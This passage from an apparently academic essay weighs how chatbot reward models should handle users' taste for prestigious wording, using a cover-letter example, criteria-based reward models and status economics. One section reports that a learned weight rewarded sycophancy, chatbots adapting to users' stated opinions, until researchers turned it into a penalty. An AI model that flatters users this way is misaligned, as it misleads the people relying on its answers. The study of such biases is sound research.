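Other kinds of data can show how strong a preference is without explaining it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two yes-or-no labels for each answer, on whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher bar. In the paper's model, these labels determine the average score and how much scores vary around it, which pairwise labels can't do. Xing found that response times in a dataset of visual comparisons carried information about how far apart two options were. But a rater may quickly decide that the grand letter clears the higher bar because she likes how distinguished it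 sounds, and neither the label nor her response time would show that reason.

### Separate scores for separate attributes

The company could score each letter's clarity, accuracy and prestige separately, instead of asking which letter is better, and then choose how much each score should count. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model of this kind from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its AI should behave. They turned the constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 in their experiments. An AI judge scored answers on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. They estimated the first set of weights from an AI's rankings of the answers.

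One of those weights rewarded sycophancy, which would have been hard to see in a reward model that gave only a total score. Gaebler and colleagues changed it to a penalty, and the trained chatbots became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training.

To score sycophancy, the judge compared the answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. A company could test for prestige similarly by removing any mention of who will read the letter and checking whether the chatbot writes more plainly. This would measure how much the chatbot adapts to an audience, though a good writer would adapt somewhat too.

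Limiting a reward model's criteria can also keep out a bias that nobody has noticed. When Gaebler and colleagues trained on labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models reproduced most of the bias, while those built from criteria reproduced much less. A reward model with no criterion for prestige can't reward prestige directly, but it could still reward it through a related criterion such as professional tone. It would also miss any aspect of quality that the criteria leave out.

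People may not be good at scoring attributes separately. In the legal study, Yang and colleagues had lawyers score documents against detailed criteria on some tasks and compare documents in pairs on others. The lawyers favoured the better document 67% of the time when comparing pairs and 54% of the time when using the criteria, where chance would give 50%. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Scoring against criteria also took more than twice as long, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation. Some of the advantage of pairwise choices may come from the lawyers' preference for length, but a company that switched to separate scores could lose information about quality.

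A rater's overall impression can also influence her scores on each criterion, which is called the halo effect. If the grand letter impresses her, she may rate it as clearer than it is, and her clarity score would then partly reflect status.

Scores from reward models can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models pick the more pleasant of two situations. One leading model was right 42% of the time with their standard prompt, but 69% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. A company that used only one prompt could easily misjudge how much its reward model favours prestige.

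### Later outcomes

Reward models could be trained on later outcomes instead of preferences where success doesn't depend on beating anyone. If a user asks how to fix a leaking tap, the company can ask her a week later whether the tap still leaks. Her answer is unlikely to depend on how distinguished the instructions sounded.

A good outcome measure is harder to find for a cover letter. Whether the applicant got the job depends on her rivals, so a chatbot trained on that outcome would learn to help applicants beat their rivals. A better measure might be whether she and the employer are both satisfied after a year, but by then the letter's effect would be hard to separate from everything else that had happened in the job.

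Similarly, Yang and colleagues consider case outcomes a poor measure of a brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side.

A less ambitious option is to ask for the preference later. In the Compar:IA data, with all the controls, a standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have tried the models for longer. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different requests or tastes from the start.

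### Reporting a range of rankings

If the company can't separate quality from status, it can report every ranking that fits the labels and a stated assumption. Suppose letters A, B and C have total scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9, and prestige of 1.0, 0.2 and 0. The company can tell from the labels that each point of prestige adds 1.0 to a letter's score, but not how much of that increase is due to status. It assumes only that the share due to status is somewhere between none and all.

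| Proportion of prestige's weight that is status | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Ranking by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | A, B, C |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | A and B tie, then C |
| All | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | B, A, C |

C is last in every case, and we can't tell whether A or B is better. The company could train on the two comparisons that don't change, A over C and B over C, and treat A and B as equal. It would lose some quality if B is better, but it wouldn't push the chatbot toward A for the sake of prestige.

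The range is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds. If grand wording also makes a letter harder to understand, it lowers quality, and status must account for more than 100% of the weight. At 120%, A's quality would be 0.8 and A would fall behind C.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend a simpler version, in which websites publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. On 27 July 2026, turning on Compar:IA's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. A reader who saw both rankings would know that these positions depend heavily on how the website treats style. But a model's correct position could lie outside the range between the two rankings. Zilinskas and colleagues also suggest randomly changing the formatting of answers while keeping their content fixed, which would show how much formatting affects votes.

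### The case for discounting status

Even if a company could measure v and s perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to count s. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that social welfare should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, we give weight to other people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help her enjoy another's misfortune.

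Some positional preferences seem to fit that description. In Imas and Madarász's model, a buyer values a print more because someone who wants it can't have it. If the excluded person stopped wanting the print, she would be better off and the buyer would be worse off.

But most preferences for status are not so hostile. Adam Smith's day-labourer wanted a linen shirt so that he could appear in public without shame, and it would be harsh to exclude that wish from social welfare. Courty and Engineer quote Harsanyi himself as saying that, apart from economic payoffs, status seems to be the most important motive in social behaviour.

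A defender of Harsanyi could reply that we should count the wish to avoid shame and exclude only the wish to see others beneath us. That distinction is reasonable, but labels wouldn't help us make it, since an applicant who fears looking uneducated and one who wants to humiliate her rivals may both pick the grand draft.

Frank's argument doesn't require us to judge anyone's motives. If everyone spends more to improve their position, nobody gets ahead, and people have less left for things whose value doesn't depend on comparison. McAdams compares this to an arms race. People may give up leisure or safety, which others rarely see, to buy things that others do see. He accepts that satisfying a wish for position is good for the person who has it, but concludes that the competition can still leave everyone worse off. Rules that limit the competition could help all the competitors, just as an arms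 treaty saves both sides money.

The best reply is that competition for status isn't always wasteful. Courty and Engineer's theory is one example. They also describe Arrow and Dasgupta's result that when people care equally about their relative position in every good, the incentives to overspend on each good cancel out, so competition for status doesn't distort what people buy.

Status seeking can even help when a market has another flaw. When firms have enough market power to charge well above cost, people may buy too little and take more leisure than is efficient. A wish to keep up with the neighbours pushes them to work and buy more. McAdams also accepts that competition for position is socially desirable in certain narrow cases, such as when job applicants work harder to outdo each other, which may give an employer better evidence of their abilities.

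In these models, waste depends on the circumstances, but the models' conditions may not hold for cover letters. Surveys suggest that people care much more about their relative income than their relative vacation time. Courty and Engineer note that this conflicts with Arrow and Dasgupta's requirement. When a chatbot writes the letter, the applicant's extra effort may disappear, along with the evidence that effort gave the employer.

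In Hopkins's model, competition for status is inefficient, but who would gain from limiting it also depends on how people compare themselves with others. If people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, the best plan for society would leave everyone better off. If they dislike both, it may leave the rich worse off, because they would have to spend less for the sake of people below them. Limiting status competition is easier to justify when the people it restrains also benefit.

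### The case for counting it

The simplest reason to count status preferences is respect for what users want. The applicant knows her profession better than the company does, and if she thinks she needs a grand letter, she may be right. A company that trained its chatbot to ignore her preference would replace her judgment with its own.

It is also hard to say what would make her preference illegitimate. People want to be respected at work and to have their friends admire their taste, and we don't usually think they should stop wanting these things. Some of these wishes depend only slightly on comparison with others. A rule excluding every positional preference would exclude the wish not to come last as well as the wish to come first.

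However, respect for the applicant's preferences doesn't clearly favour training on her labels. She picks the grand letter when other people's letters stay the same. But if status is an advantage over others, she would choose plain letters if her choice applied to everybody. Many of the parents in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues were in a similar position.

Supporters of counting status could reply that the company has no right to make this collective choice for its users, who never voted on it. But the company makes a choice even if it trains on the labels unchanged, because doing so treats all of a shared taste as quality. The result by Ferrara and colleagues shows that someone has to decide how much of that taste to treat this way.

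### Helping one user outdo her rivals

Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot for a letter that will beat the other candidates'. On Harsanyi's view, wanting the job isn't antisocial, so the chatbot should help. If she wants help spreading a false rumour about a rival, it should refuse. A chatbot whose designers count status preferences should also refuse, because the rumour would harm the rival.

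Frank's argument gives more reason for hesitation, since any advantage she gains is someone else's loss. But if one chatbot refuses, her rivals can use another, and only she is worse off. That is why Frank and McAdams look for rules that apply to everyone. Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept that the chatbot should write her an honest and impressive letter.

They have much more reason to disagree about training every output towards prestige. That would also give grand prose to people who only wanted to understand a medical leaflet. With separate scores, a company could give prestige no weight by default and a positive weight when a user asks for it, so the applicant would still get the letter she wanted.

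Suppose 10% of applicants ask for a grand letter and the rest get plain ones. Using the earlier values, each grand letter scores 0.5 on quality and is 0.9 above the average in prestige, for a total of 1.4. Each plain letter scores 1.0 on quality and is 0.1 below the average in prestige, for a total of 0.9. The average total across all applicants is 0.95, compared with 0.5 if the chatbot wrote grand letters for everyone.

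This arrangement may not last in a contest, because anyone with a plain letter could gain 0.5 by asking for a grand one. If everyone did, the average would fall to 0.5 anyway. The employer is better placed to prevent that than the chatbot company, for instance by replacing the letter with a short test of the work.
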